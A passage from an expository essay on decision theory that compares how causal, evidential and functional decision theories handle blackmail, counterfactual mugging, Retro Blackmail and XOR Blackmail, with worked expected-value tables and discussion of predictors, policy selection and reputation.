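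The traveller gives up $1,000 in town for a better chance of saving $1,000,000. A blackmail victim who refuses saves $1,000 when the prediction is right but loses $1,000,000 when it is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a follower of FDT refuses blackmail for the same reason that he takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where he can see what is in both boxes. However, that reasoning depends on a far more accurate predictor in the blackmail case.

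The thresholds also show that a follower of FDT would not refuse every demand. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 0.09 percent of refusers, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, however much she asks for. He would therefore pay a demand for $800. He would also pay $1,000 if she raised the harm to $1,200,000 and her error rate stayed the same, because refusing would then cost him $1,080 on average. Oddly, a blackmailer can get money out of him only if she is known to make occasional mistakes, though those mistakes also cost her money.

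Two error rates are also easy to confuse. A refuser's losses depend on how often the blackmailer threatens people who would refuse, while the blackmailer's profit depends on what proportion of the people she threatens will refuse. In the Mechanical Blackmail problem, she gains $1,000 from each victim who pays and loses $1,000,000 on each who doesn't. If only one person in 2,000 would refuse, she could threaten everybody without predicting anything and still make about $500 per letter. Her assumption that everyone pays would be right 99.95 percent of the time but wrong about every refuser, so that accuracy figure doesn't tell a victim which policy is better for him.

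### How an agent selects a policy

The inequality compares policies, but a victim who has received the letter must choose an action. Soares and Fallenstein propose a two-stage method they call policy selection. The victim first finds the best policy, and only then uses what he has observed to look up the action it prescribes.

In the Counterfactual Blackmail problem, the agent compares two policies for responding to a message about the virus. If its policy were to pay, the researcher would predict this and release the virus, and the agent would lose $100 million. If its policy were to refuse, the researcher would predict this too and leave the virus alone, so the agent would lose nothing. The agent therefore selects the policy of refusing, and follows it if it finds that it has received a message.

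A follower of CDT starts by taking the message into account. The researcher has already released the virus, so the agent compares only the two losses that are still possible and accepts the smaller one by paying. Soares and Fallenstein imagine the agent regretting that the researcher released the virus, then making the best of things. The agent is right about what its payment will cause, but the researcher released the virus because she had worked out that the agent would reason this way.

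MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the difference in two short formulas. With words in place of most of their symbols, an agent maximises one of these quantities:

CDT: E[utility | do(act), observation]

FDT: E[utility | do(rule)]

E is the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". "Do" marks an intervention, which sets something to a chosen value without changing whatever normally causes it. The formula for CDT includes the observation, so the victim has received the letter in both of the options he compares. The formula for FDT leaves out the observation, so receiving the letter can be likely under one rule, or policy, and unlikely under another.

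An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on its act instead of intervening on it, but it still conditions on what it has observed. It therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where its choice is evidence about what is in the closed box, yet pays the blackmailer, because once it has read the letter, its choice cannot be evidence about whether the blackmailer sent it.

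MacDermott and colleagues apply the formulas to the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, though they do not discuss blackmail. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the chooser to take that box alone if he sees the money. On seeing it, followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes, while followers of FDT take only the second. FDT also considers subjunctive dependence, which CDT ignores, but they argue that it plays no part here. Someone who accepted only ordinary causes and effects would also take one box if he chose a rule without conditioning on what he saw.

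According to Soares and Fallenstein, a version of CDT that selects policies would also refuse in the Counterfactual Blackmail problem, and it needs no special account of how a choice is related to a prediction. A person can therefore accept the argument for refusing without believing that his decision affects an earlier forecast, as long as he thinks he should follow the policy that would have been best to adopt before the forecast.

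Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the letter still affects what a follower of FDT does when he selects a policy, because he learns from it which output of his decision procedure he is choosing. He is choosing what the procedure does when a letter comes, whereas without a letter he would have been choosing what it does when none comes. Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent in their story acts, in a sense, as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

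### Why a follower of CDT would pay to be bound

A follower of CDT would pay a lawyer to tie up his money before the blackmailer made her prediction. Signing the papers would cause her to predict a refusal and leave him alone, and CDT counts benefits that an act causes.

The inequality also shows how much he should be willing to spend on the arrangement. Against a perfect blackmailer who would otherwise threaten him, it saves him $1,000, so he should be willing to pay the lawyer up to that amount. If she misjudges 0.09 percent of refusers, he saves only $100 on average, and if she misjudges more than 0.1 percent, he should not sign even for free. The agent in the Counterfactual Blackmail problem should be willing to spend up to $100 million to bind itself. It has to do so before the researcher obtains its source code, because after that a follower of CDT no longer treats her prediction as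 an effect of binding itself.

CDT therefore recommends building an agent that refuses, but it also recommends paying once the message has arrived. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent wants the same things at both times. The recommendation changes because refusing can prevent the threat only before the prediction is made. Once the threat has been made, refusing can only cause the crash. An agent that follows CDT can foresee this change, so it would spend money to stop its later self from acting on the new recommendation.

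Topper regards this as a weakness of CDT, because committing oneself usually costs something. A follower of FDT gets the same result without a lawyer, because an accurate predictor can foresee that he will refuse. Topper calls this "costless commitment" and adds that it works better the more accurate the predictor is. Although the follower of FDT doesn't have to pay to commit himself, he still loses $1,000,000 if the blackmailer threatens him by mistake, just as the man who went to the lawyer does.

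### Reputation is a different reason to refuse

People often advise against paying blackmailers because a blackmailer who gets paid will come back for more. This is good advice in many cases, but it concerns later threats. If other blackmailers hear that the victim refused, some will leave him alone. His refusal causes this, so a follower of causal decision theory can count it as a benefit.

Whether refusing is worth its cost depends on how many later threats the victim can expect. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying, so it would have to prevent 999 later demands for $1,000 before he broke even. In Counterfactual Blackmail, refusing costs $50 million more than paying if the crash does $150 million of damage. Preventing one later $100 million demand would more than cover that, so a follower of CDT could easily have reason to refuse if it expected other researchers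 to try the same trick.

Even with many future threats, it is surprisingly hard to show that reputation works among perfectly rational people. The standard example is the chain-store paradox, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one after another. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, and each earns 2, or start a price war, and neither earns anything. The chain is much like a victim who faces 20 blackmailers in turn. Sharing a market is like paying a blackmailer, and starting a price war is like refusing.

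If the chain fought the first three competitors and that frightened off the other 17, it would earn 85, compared with 40 for sharing in every town. But in the last town it has no later competitors to frighten, so it will share. The competitor in the nineteenth town knows that nothing the chain does there will change what happens in the twentieth, so it expects the chain to share in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies in every earlier town, back to the first, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain never fights.

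Trockel (1986) describes the paradox as a conflict between this formal analysis and Selten's own view that deterrence was plausible. Kreps and Wilson (1982) responded in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. If competitors think the chain might be one of the few that enjoy a price war, each fight makes this seem more likely. An ordinary chain can then gain by fighting early, since competitors may mistake it for one that likes fighting. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, also explained how a reputation for fighting could keep competitors away.

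Repetition alone is therefore not enough to make a follower of CDT refuse when he faces a known number of blackmailers. If they all know his payoffs and how he reasons, he will pay the last one, so he has no reason to refuse any of the others. He has a reason to refuse only if they are a little unsure about him, for example about whether he is so proud that he would rather be ruined than pay.

These considerations don't apply in the Mechanical Blackmail and Counterfactual Blackmail problems, because there is only one threat and nobody else will learn how the victim responded. A follower of CDT then has nothing to gain by refusing, but an agent that selects policies still refuses, because its policy affects whether it is threatened at all. It would refuse the last of 20 blackmailers for the same reason, so the backward induction from the last town fails at its first step.

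Topper compares being predicted to having a reputation that takes effect immediately. In ordinary game theory, a player's action in one round can affect only how others treat him in later rounds. If the others can partly see how he makes decisions, what he is going to do can affect how they treat him in the present round. The comparison helps explain why refusing can be useful even once. But it leaves out the main point in dispute, which is that a reputation comes from past acts, while the act the blackmailer predicts has not happened yet.

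Real threats usually involve both reasons, so refusing may seem obviously right in an example only because of its effect on future threats. To separate the two reasons, we can imagine that the victim is dying and that nobody will ever find out what he did. If refusing then seems pointless, it probably seemed right in the original example because of reputation.

### What the refuser gives up

Refusers lose nothing by refusing if the blackmailer always predicts correctly who will refuse, but some lose $1,000,000 if the blackmailer makes mistakes.

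Suppose 10,000 people would refuse to pay a blackmailer and 10,000 others would pay. She threatens all the payers and, by mistake, 0.09 percent of the refusers. The payers lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Nine refusers lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total, and the other 9,991 lose nothing. As a group, the refusers lose $1 million less than the payers, or $100 less each on average, but the whole cost of refusing falls on nine people.

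Topper ran computer simulations in which a policy with better average earnings spreads through a population. In one, 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half following FDT, repeatedly faced the problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor was 99 percent accurate, and agents that earned more were more likely to be copied. FDT agents quickly took over, even when the population began with none and they appeared only through random mutation. But Topper's program rewards agents for their average earnings, so the result mainly confirms the calculation that FDT earns more on average in this problem. The predictor's mistakes also do little harm here to a person disposed to take one box, because he can still take the smaller prize if the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty.

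If the blackmailer threatens a refuser by mistake, the refuser has no smaller prize to fall back on. The average also assumes that losing $1,000,000 is 1,000 times as bad for him as losing $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares can assume this because their dollars stand for utility, but for most people with real money, losing everything they own would be more than 1,000 times as bad as losing a thousandth of it. If it were 2,000 times as bad, the break-even error rate would fall to 0.05 percent, and a person facing an error rate of 0.09 percent should adopt a policy of paying.

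Even when refusing loses less on average, each of the nine people who receive letters could still save $999,000 by sending the blackmailer $1,000. Each can also work out that she has misjudged him. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a follower of FDT in this position refuses and loses the $1,000,000.

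## Counterfactual mugging and the cost paid in the actual world

The nine refusers who receive letters by mistake follow a policy that is good only because the blackmailer leaves refusers alone in other situations. A problem called counterfactual mugging has the same feature but contains no threat, which makes it easier to ask whether it can be rational to accept a loss in the actual world for the sake of a world that might have been.

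### The coin and the $100

Vladimir Nesov (2009) described the problem in a LessWrong post, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells a man that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks him for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given him $10,000, but only if it had predicted that he would hand over the $100 after tails. The man had never heard of this game and will never meet Omega again. Paying will have no effect other than transferring the $100.

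Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, because a refuser neither pays after tails nor receives anything after heads. Once the coin has landed tails, paying leaves him $100 worse off than refusing.

If the player had known about the game in advance, he could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party unless he paid Omega. After tails, he would then have paid the $100 to avoid losing $1,000. But Nesov specifies that the player learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so he has no chance to sign such a contract.

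According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so a man might pay for the sake of a version of himself who saw heads. Nesov also rules out this reason for paying by supposing that the coin lands tails in almost every branch, which means practically nobody receives the $10,000.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists how followers of different decision theories respond. A follower of CDT refuses because paying would only cause him to lose $100. A follower of EDT also refuses, because he already knows that the coin landed tails and paying would give him no evidence that it landed heads. A follower of UDT pays because he chooses the policy that was best before the toss. Followers of CDT and EDT therefore pay a perfect blackmailer but not Omega, while followers of UDT do the reverse.

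The same problem can arise without Omega's unusual powers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. A player draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to her opponent, who then estimates the chance that it is high. She loses nothing if he is sure that the card is low, 25 cents if he thinks the two equally likely, and $1 if he is sure that it is high. When she draws a low card, showing it would save her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent will know that any card she hides is high, so she will lose 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses 25 cents every time. A player who hides a low card gives up 25 cents to reduce what she would have lost if she had drawn a high one. Her opponent needs to understand how she plays, but he doesn't have to predict her perfectly.

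### Nesov and Armstrong on locally costly acts

Nesov compared blackmail with counterfactual mugging in the discussion of his later post on the meaning of "blackmail". He guessed that in both, a person accepts a loss in the actual world for the sake of other possible worlds. A person pays Omega to make another world better, but refuses a blackmailer to make it more probable that nobody threatens him in the first place. Nesov concluded that a person is being blackmailed when he wishes the situation weren't happening and the correct action is the one that makes it as improbable as possible.

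Armstrong objected that this definition was too broad because it describes the blackmailer as well as the victim. A man who threatens to set off bombs if his demand is rejected has committed himself to acting against his own interest in the world where the victim rejects it, just as a victim who defies him has committed himself to doing so in the world where the threat has been made. Armstrong thought the definition also covered many ordinary negotiations.

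Nesov replied that Armstrong had left out some of the blackmailer's options. The blackmailer can decide not to blackmail anybody, whether or not the victim would have given in. He therefore controls both how good and how probable the other worlds are, whereas in Nesov's pattern the victim controls only their probability. Armstrong did not see how this answered him. A nuclear blackmailer, he wrote, is "committing to a locally negative course" to make the world where he would have to follow it less probable and the world where his victim gives in more probable. The phrase was Armstrong's, and he applied it to the blackmailer to show that Nesov's idea was too general. He asked for a simple model that would certainly count as blackmail. Nesov answered that simple blackmail certainly counted, but he did not supply a model.

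A policy of refusing blackmail leaves the Countess worse off if the Baron blackmails her, but a Baron who foresees her refusal won't blackmail her. The Baron's blackmail tactic works similarly, since it leaves him worse off if she refuses, but a Countess who adapts to it will pay. Each of them gains from being ready to do something that would make their own situation worse if they had to do it.

Armstrong's objection therefore succeeds against Nesov's definition, which describes deterrent commitments in general. But Nesov's reply identifies a real difference between the two people. The Baron can get his payoff of 0 without any commitment, by leaving the Countess alone. She needs a policy of refusing because her own payoff of 0 depends on his leaving her alone. To use this difference in a definition, Nesov would have to say what counts as leaving someone alone, which is the problem of the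 default again.

### Changed probabilities and changed payoffs

Although Nesov's definition fails, his contrast between the two problems can be made exact. The value of a policy is the sum, over all possible worlds, of each world's probability given the policy multiplied by its utility given the policy:

V(policy) = Σ P(world | policy) × U(world, policy)

One policy can therefore do better than another by changing either factor. In the table below, the blackmailer is a perfect predictor and a responsive threatener, meaning that she threatens only people she expects to pay. She demands $100, threatens a harm of $150, and always carries it out if the victim refuses.

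| Problem | Policy | First world | Second world | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | Pay | heads: ½ × $10,000 | tails: ½ × −$100 | $4,950 |
| Mugging | Refuse | heads: ½ × $0 | tails: ½ × $0 | $0 |
| Blackmail | Pay | threat: 1 × −$100 | no threat: 0 × $0 | −$100 |
| Blackmail | Refuse | threat: 0 × −$150 | no threat: 1 × $0 | $0 |

In counterfactual mugging, the choice of policy doesn't affect the coin's odds. Paying makes the tails world $100 worse and the heads world $10,000 better. In blackmail, refusing makes the threatened world $50 worse and doesn't change the world without a threat, but it lowers the probability of the threatened world from 1 to 0.

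If 1,000 people with a policy of paying meet Omega, about 500 of them will lose $100 and get nothing for it. A payer therefore has to accept that a gain in one world can outweigh a loss in another. People with a policy of refusing blackmail don't have to accept this when they meet perfect responsive threateners, because none of them will lose anything.

The contrast between probabilities and payoffs depends partly on how we divide the worlds. We could count "heads, and Omega pays" and "heads, and Omega pays nothing" as two worlds instead of one. A policy of paying would then change their probabilities, much as a policy of refusing does in blackmail. Under either division, half of the agents with a policy of paying in the mugging lose $100, while agents with a policy of refusing blackmail lose nothing.

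### A case that combines the two

Blackmail can also harm some of those who refuse to pay. Suppose that the threatener tosses a fair coin and hides the result from her victim. If it lands heads, she threatens him whether or not he would pay. If it lands tails, she threatens him only if she predicts that he will pay, and her predictions are always correct. The demand is again 100 and the harm 150.

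| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Refuse | −150 | 0 | −75 |

Refusing is the better policy because it halves the chance of a threat, while the harm is only 1.5 times the demand. But whenever the coin lands heads, a refuser loses 150, which is 50 more than he would have lost by paying.

A refuser who receives a threat in this case can also work out that the coin landed heads, because on tails the threatener would have left him alone. He is then in much the same position as the man whom Omega asks for $100. He gives up 50 by refusing, and in exchange he would have saved 100 if the coin had landed tails.

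If the threatener showed him the coin, he could pay on heads and refuse on tails. On heads, she would have threatened him anyway, so he would lose only 100. On tails, she would predict his refusal and leave him alone. His average loss would be 50 instead of 75. A follower of UDT would adopt this policy, since a policy chosen in advance can still use what he learns later. He can respond differently to heads and tails, provided that his response to one doesn't affect what happens in the other.

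A small change to the threatener's rule removes that condition. Suppose she shows him the coin, but on tails she threatens him only if she predicts that he *would have paid on heads*. Someone who pays on heads loses 100 there and also faces a threat on tails, where he does best to pay 100. Someone who refuses on heads loses 150 there and nothing on tails. The averages are 100 and 75 again. But this time the victim sees heads before he decides, and refusing then costs him 50 more than paying, for the benefit of a tails world that he knows did not happen. This is a counterfactual mugging in which refusing to pay is the sacrifice. Someone who would refuse to give Omega $100 on the grounds that only the actual world matters should, for the same reason, pay this threatener when he sees heads.

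### Arguments for paying Omega

Most arguments for paying begin with what the man would have wanted before the toss. Soares and Fallenstein trace this approach to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 that people should choose whole policies. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined the coin landing heads and Omega telling the man that it would have given him $10,000 if it had not predicted that he would refuse to pay after tails. He would then wish he were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails are equally likely in advance, he should want to be that sort of person, which requires him to actually pay if the coin lands tails.

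Another commenter answered that the odds are no longer equal. Omega has tossed the coin, the man has lost, and paying won't improve his chances of anything. The same disagreement about dispositions and acts divides people over Newcomb's problem. The payer's position is harder, though, because he gets nothing for his $100, whereas people who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually find a million dollars in it.

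The argument about the sort of person one wants to be also applies to blackmail, where it is stronger than in counterfactual mugging. A person disposed to refuse gets fewer threats in the actual world, so he can approve of that disposition without caring about any other world.

A related argument concerns consistency. Before meeting Omega, a person can see that he would do well to be a payer. If his decision theory would have him spend money now to stop himself from following it later, he has a reason to replace it. A critic later accepted this argument for future muggings but denied that it settled what to do about one that had already begun. He also thought it circular to argue that payers do better on average, since the average includes the heads world and the two sides disagree about whether that world should count. His opponent replied that the problem as stated includes both results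 of the toss, so a person who considers only tails has changed it to one in which a stranger asks him for $100.

A symmetrical version of the problem avoids the charge of circularity. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the man $10,000 if he would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who pays in both cases ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands, while someone who cares only about the result he has seen refuses and ends up with nothing. The payer does better in the actual world, even by the standards of someone who cares only about that world.

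This is a good argument against always ignoring unrealised worlds, but it doesn't show that he should pay in Nesov's original problem. In the symmetrical version, a man may reasonably expect to make the same choice after heads as after tails. He can then treat his payment as a sign that Omega will reward him, and pay because he wants the $10,000 for himself. In the original problem, he has no reward to expect. The argument adds little to the case for refusing a perfect responsive threatener, since the refuser is already better off in whichever world is actual.

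Some people argue that he should pay because he might be a simulation. Omega may have to simulate him being asked for the money to make its prediction. If he is the simulation, paying will cause Omega to give the real man $10,000, so even a follower of CDT could have a reason to pay if he cares about the real man's finances. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether a follower of CDT can arrive at the policy that is best in advance by adjusting his beliefs about which situation he is in.

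The simple form of this argument depends on how many simulations Omega runs. Suppose Omega asks for $101 and offers a prize of $100. A policy of paying then loses 50 cents on average. But if Omega runs two simulations, and the man concludes that he has a two-thirds chance of being one of them, he will calculate that paying gains $33 on average. He would therefore accept a losing policy because of the number of simulations. A blackmail victim could likewise suspect that he exists only in the blackmailer's prediction, and refuse so that the real victim is not threatened. He would face the same problem of how to count simulations.

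Another commenter tried to make paying seem natural with a story about neighbours. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. A man is away from home, so his neighbour buys one for him, and it loses. Many people feel that he should pay the neighbour back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when the neighbour bought it. But he will go on living next door, and repaying the neighbour encourages more such favours. The neighbour also never said that he would have handed over the winnings only to a man who would have repaid him for a losing ticket. The story shows that people will pay for a good bet that failed, but they may do so mostly out of friendship.

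### Arguments for keeping the $100

The simplest reason to refuse is that paying gives up real money for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual. Nesov himself asks whether giving up $100 for such a gain counts as winning, which LessWrong's writers commonly treat as the purpose of rationality. On this view, someone who pays out of loyalty to a principle of choice defeats the principle's purpose, which was to help him win.

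This argument counts against refusing a threatener who makes mistakes or tosses a coin of her own, because some refusers suffer a real harm. The nine refusers with letters could use it to justify paying. It doesn't count against a policy of refusing a perfect responsive threatener, because that policy never leads to harm in the actual world.

Other critics doubt that paying is the best policy even in advance. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, an equally trustworthy being that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If someone will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Refusing is better if *p* is above about 33 percent. Another commenter had put the threshold at 9/29, or about 31 percent, using a prize ten times the payment instead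 of Nesov's hundred times.

One answer is that we can just as easily imagine a third being that rewards people who would have paid Omega. With no evidence for either silent being, their effects cancel out, leaving only Omega's offer to consider. The exchange still shows that the value of a policy depends on which beings a person expected to meet before meeting any. A critic who made the same objection to refusing blackmail would have to suppose that someone punishes people for being willing to refuse. Blackmailers have an obvious reason to look for victims who will pay, but it is harder to see why anyone would seek out and punish people who refuse.

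The man also has to decide how far back to go when he asks which policy was best. A follower of UDT who came into existence already knowing that the coin had landed tails would refuse, because the heads world would never have had any weight in his calculations. *Embedded Agency* mentions a related limit, that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. Far more people have considered what they would do about a threat than have planned for a meeting with Omega, so a victim of blackmail can more plausibly claim to be following a policy that an earlier self would have chosen.

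One commenter raised the stakes. In this version, Omega would have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way, but now asks the man to murder 15 people. A calculation made before the toss could favour a policy of agreeing. Another commenter replied that a man who seems to hear such a request is more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. That may well be true, but it is a reason to doubt that the situation is real, and one could still ask what the man should do if it were. Refusing a fallible blackmailer raises the same problem, since the harm she carries out by mistake might be 15 deaths.

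### Refusing both the blackmailer and Omega

A person who refuses blackmail on principle can consistently refuse to pay Omega too, despite the similarity between the two problems, and there are several grounds for doing so. A follower of CDT can refuse both if he bound himself to refuse threats before the blackmailer made her prediction but made no arrangement about Omega. Someone who chooses policies in advance can refuse both if he thinks that blackmailers are common and that beings who reward payers are no more likely than beings who reward refusers. Someone who counts only actual gains and losses can approve of a policy of refusing perfect responsive threateners, because it saves him money in the actual world, and object to paying Omega because it doesn't.

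MacDermott and colleagues give a formula for FDT that differs from the one for CDT in two ways: it evaluates rules instead of acts, and it leaves out the observation. They argue that a person needs both changes to act as he would have committed himself to act. Evaluating rules is not enough by itself to make him pay Omega, because if he takes it as given that the coin landed tails, the rule of paying still costs him $100 and brings him nothing.

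But he could set aside only the observations that depend on his own policy and take the rest as given. Whether he receives a threat from a responsive threatener depends on his policy, so he sets the threat aside and refuses to pay. Omega's coin flip does not, so he takes tails as given and keeps his $100. In the combined case, he refuses if the coin is hidden. He pays in the last version, where the threatener shows him heads and would have used his response to heads to decide what to do on tails.

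This position is coherent, but it looks expensive in the symmetrical mugging. After heads, someone who holds it would prefer a rule of refusing on heads and paying on tails, which would bring him $10,000 at no cost. After tails, he would prefer the reverse. He therefore refuses either way and gets nothing, while someone who pays either way gets $9,900. He can also lose in the actual world if a blackmailer who is usually right threatens him by mistake, because he still sets the letter aside, refuses, and suffers the harm.

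## Whether the victim's choice controls the threat

Setting the threat aside before deciding makes sense only if the threat depends on the victim's policy. By the time the victim opens the letter, the blackmailer has already made her prediction and started her program, and he can no longer change either. Proponents of FDT hold that her prediction still depends on his choice, in a sense that doesn't require a signal to travel back in time.

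### Causation, correlation and subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this sense with calculators. A scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down whatever number it displays. If it had displayed a different number, she would have written that number instead, because the display causes what she writes. Suppose that her calculator is pink and that, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. Someone who knew that the two matched could infer the colour of one from the other. The colours are correlated, but neither depends on the other, because the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

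Now suppose that both calculators work out 6288 + 1048. The one in Paris displays 7336, so the one in Tokyo almost certainly does too, barring a fault. No signal passes between them; they agree because they are computing the same sum, which has only one answer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terminology, both displays subjunctively depend on the function that the two machines compute. We would expect the same agreement from a calculator built on the far side of the universe by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves, so the agreement does not require a common cause such as human design.

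In the blackmail problem, the victim decides what to do when he reads the letter, but the blackmailer has already worked through the same decision to predict his response. If her model of him is accurate, his act and her prediction are results of the same calculation. If the model is only fairly good, they will still match most of the time.

Each theory tells a chooser to imagine acting differently, but they disagree about what else he should imagine changing. In EDT, he changes everything correlated with the act, given what he already knows. In CDT, he changes only what the act causes, and in FDT, he changes whatever depends on the output of his decision procedure. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that CDT and FDT use the same formula for expected utility. Both divide the facts into those upstream and those downstream of the choice, and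 the choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the upstream facts. The blackmailer's prediction is upstream of the victim's act but downstream of the victim's decision procedure, so the victim's choice can change the prediction's probability in FDT but not in CDT.

A follower of FDT who receives the letter in Mechanical Blackmail compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, his procedure outputs "pay" when a letter comes. The blackmailer foresees this and sends her letter, and he loses $1,000. In the other, his procedure outputs "refuse". He would lose $1,000,000 if a letter came, but she foresees his refusal, so the chance that one comes falls to about zero. He prefers the second world, so he refuses. A follower of CDT varies only whether he pays, so the letter has arrived in both worlds he compares, and he pays.

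The first comparison looks absurd because the victim is holding a letter while he considers a world in which nobody sent one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the follower of CDT also considers an impossible world, in which a perfect predictor has sent a letter to someone who refuses. This reply is fair if the blackmailer predicts perfectly. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the world that the follower of CDT considers is possible, because a few refusers do receive letters.

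### Retro Blackmail

A CDT agent can protect itself against Mechanical Blackmail by committing to refuse early enough to cause the blackmailer to predict a refusal. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, the commitment always comes too late to affect the prediction.

The victim is again a rich artificial agent, and the researcher again has a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She has a copy of the agent's original source code. After she obtains it, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent can modify itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows this, and she uses the original code to predict whether the agent would modify itself and whether it would end up paying. A rough human equivalent would be a blackmailer who knew her victim only when he was a child, and who predicts from his character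 then what kind of man he has made himself into.

A CDT agent treats itself and the researcher's copy of it as separate choosers. If the copy would accept the modification, the researcher expects a refusal and leaves the agent alone, whatever the agent itself does. If the copy would decline, the researcher releases the virus, and the agent loses $150 million if it has made itself unable to pay, or $100 million if it can still pay. Accepting the modification therefore never helps and may cost an extra $50 million, so the agent declines.

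The agent might even spend money to avoid the modification. If it thinks the copy would decline with probability *r*, its freedom to pay is worth *r* × $50 million, or $25 million at *r* = ½. Soares and Fallenstein note that, depending on how one draws the causal diagram, *r* could consistently be 1. The agent would then pay $49 million to avoid the modification and, after also meeting the researcher's demand, would lose $149 million in total.

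An agent that treats the copy's choice as its own reasons differently and accepts the modification. The copy starts from the same code and faces the same decision, so it will come to the same conclusion. If the agent accepts, the copy accepts too, the researcher expects a refusal, and the agent loses nothing. If the agent declines, so does the copy, and the agent loses $100 million.

Retro Blackmail also shows a limit of policy selection without subjunctive dependence. A version of CDT that selects policies refuses in the Counterfactual Blackmail problem, but Soares and Fallenstein say that it pays in Retro Blackmail. The code that the researcher studies existed before the agent made any choices, so the agent could never have caused her to read something different. For the same reason, a self-modifying agent that starts with CDT would not fix this fault on its own. It would learn to handle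 predictions based on its later code, but would remain vulnerable to blackmail by anyone with a copy of its original code.

A causal decision theorist could answer that the agent should do what it would have committed to do before its code was written. But the agent didn't exist then, so it couldn't have committed to anything. It has to assume that its present decision determines what the original code was like, which is very close to FDT's own claim.

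A follower of EDT would also accept the modification, unless it was already certain what it would do, because learning that it had accepted would be very good news about the copy. Retro Blackmail therefore shows what goes wrong when an agent considers only the causal effects of its choice, but it cannot show whether correlation is enough or whether the agent needs subjunctive dependence.

### The termite letter

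For that, Soares and Fallenstein have another problem, which they call Evidential Blackmail. An agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that will force him to resign, in which case it will lose $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. She has drafted a message asking for $100 million, and she sends it if exactly one of two things is true:

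- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the message; or
- there is a scandal, and the agent will not pay on receiving the message.

The message states this rule but not which of the two is true. Later papers replace the scandal with a termite infestation that would cost a homeowner $1,000,000, and lower the demand to $1,000. They call the problem XOR Blackmail, after the logical operator "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

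Suppose the message arrives. A follower of EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only the $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is the better news, so it pays. The average losses from the two policies look very different:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | message arrives, agent loses $100 million | no message, agent loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
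| Refuse | no message, agent loses nothing | message arrives, agent loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The scandal is equally likely in both rows. A payer pays $100 million in 99.6 percent of cases and gets nothing for it, because the researcher writes to payers only when there is no scandal. She writes to refusers only when the scandal is real, so her letter gives them a free and reliable warning. Followers of EDT would pay, and she could make a living from them if she found enough of them.

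Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse, but Yudkowsky and Soares show that they do so for different reasons. Suppose the victim has termites, receives the letter and refuses. If he follows CDT, he thinks that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would be $1,000 poorer. He is imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. If he follows FDT, he thinks that if he had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter, but he would still have termites. Soares and Levinstein (2017) say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that his choice affects only when the letters come, and conclude that paying is worse whether or not he has termites.

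In the Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, the follower of FDT refuses because the harm itself depends on the prediction. The termite letter becomes more like this problem if the predictor writes to every householder once a year and puts termites in the houses of those she expects to refuse, whether or not this ever earns her anything. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000,000 a year and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the follower of FDT pays. The follower of CDT still refuses, because the termites are already either in the house or not when he reads the letter. FDT therefore recommends refusing some demands for money and paying others, according to what depends on the victim's answer.

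The original letter is not a threat in the sense used so far, because the sender has not committed herself to harming anyone and did not cause the termites. Yudkowsky later objected to the name XOR Blackmail because people do not normally use "blackmail" for something like this. His objection matters for what the example can prove. A follower of EDT pays the termite letter because he counts a correlation that he should ignore. Correcting that error would not stop him from paying in the Mechanical Blackmail, where he pays because, once he has the letter, his choice is no longer evidence about whether the blackmailer sent it.

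### Replies on behalf of EDT

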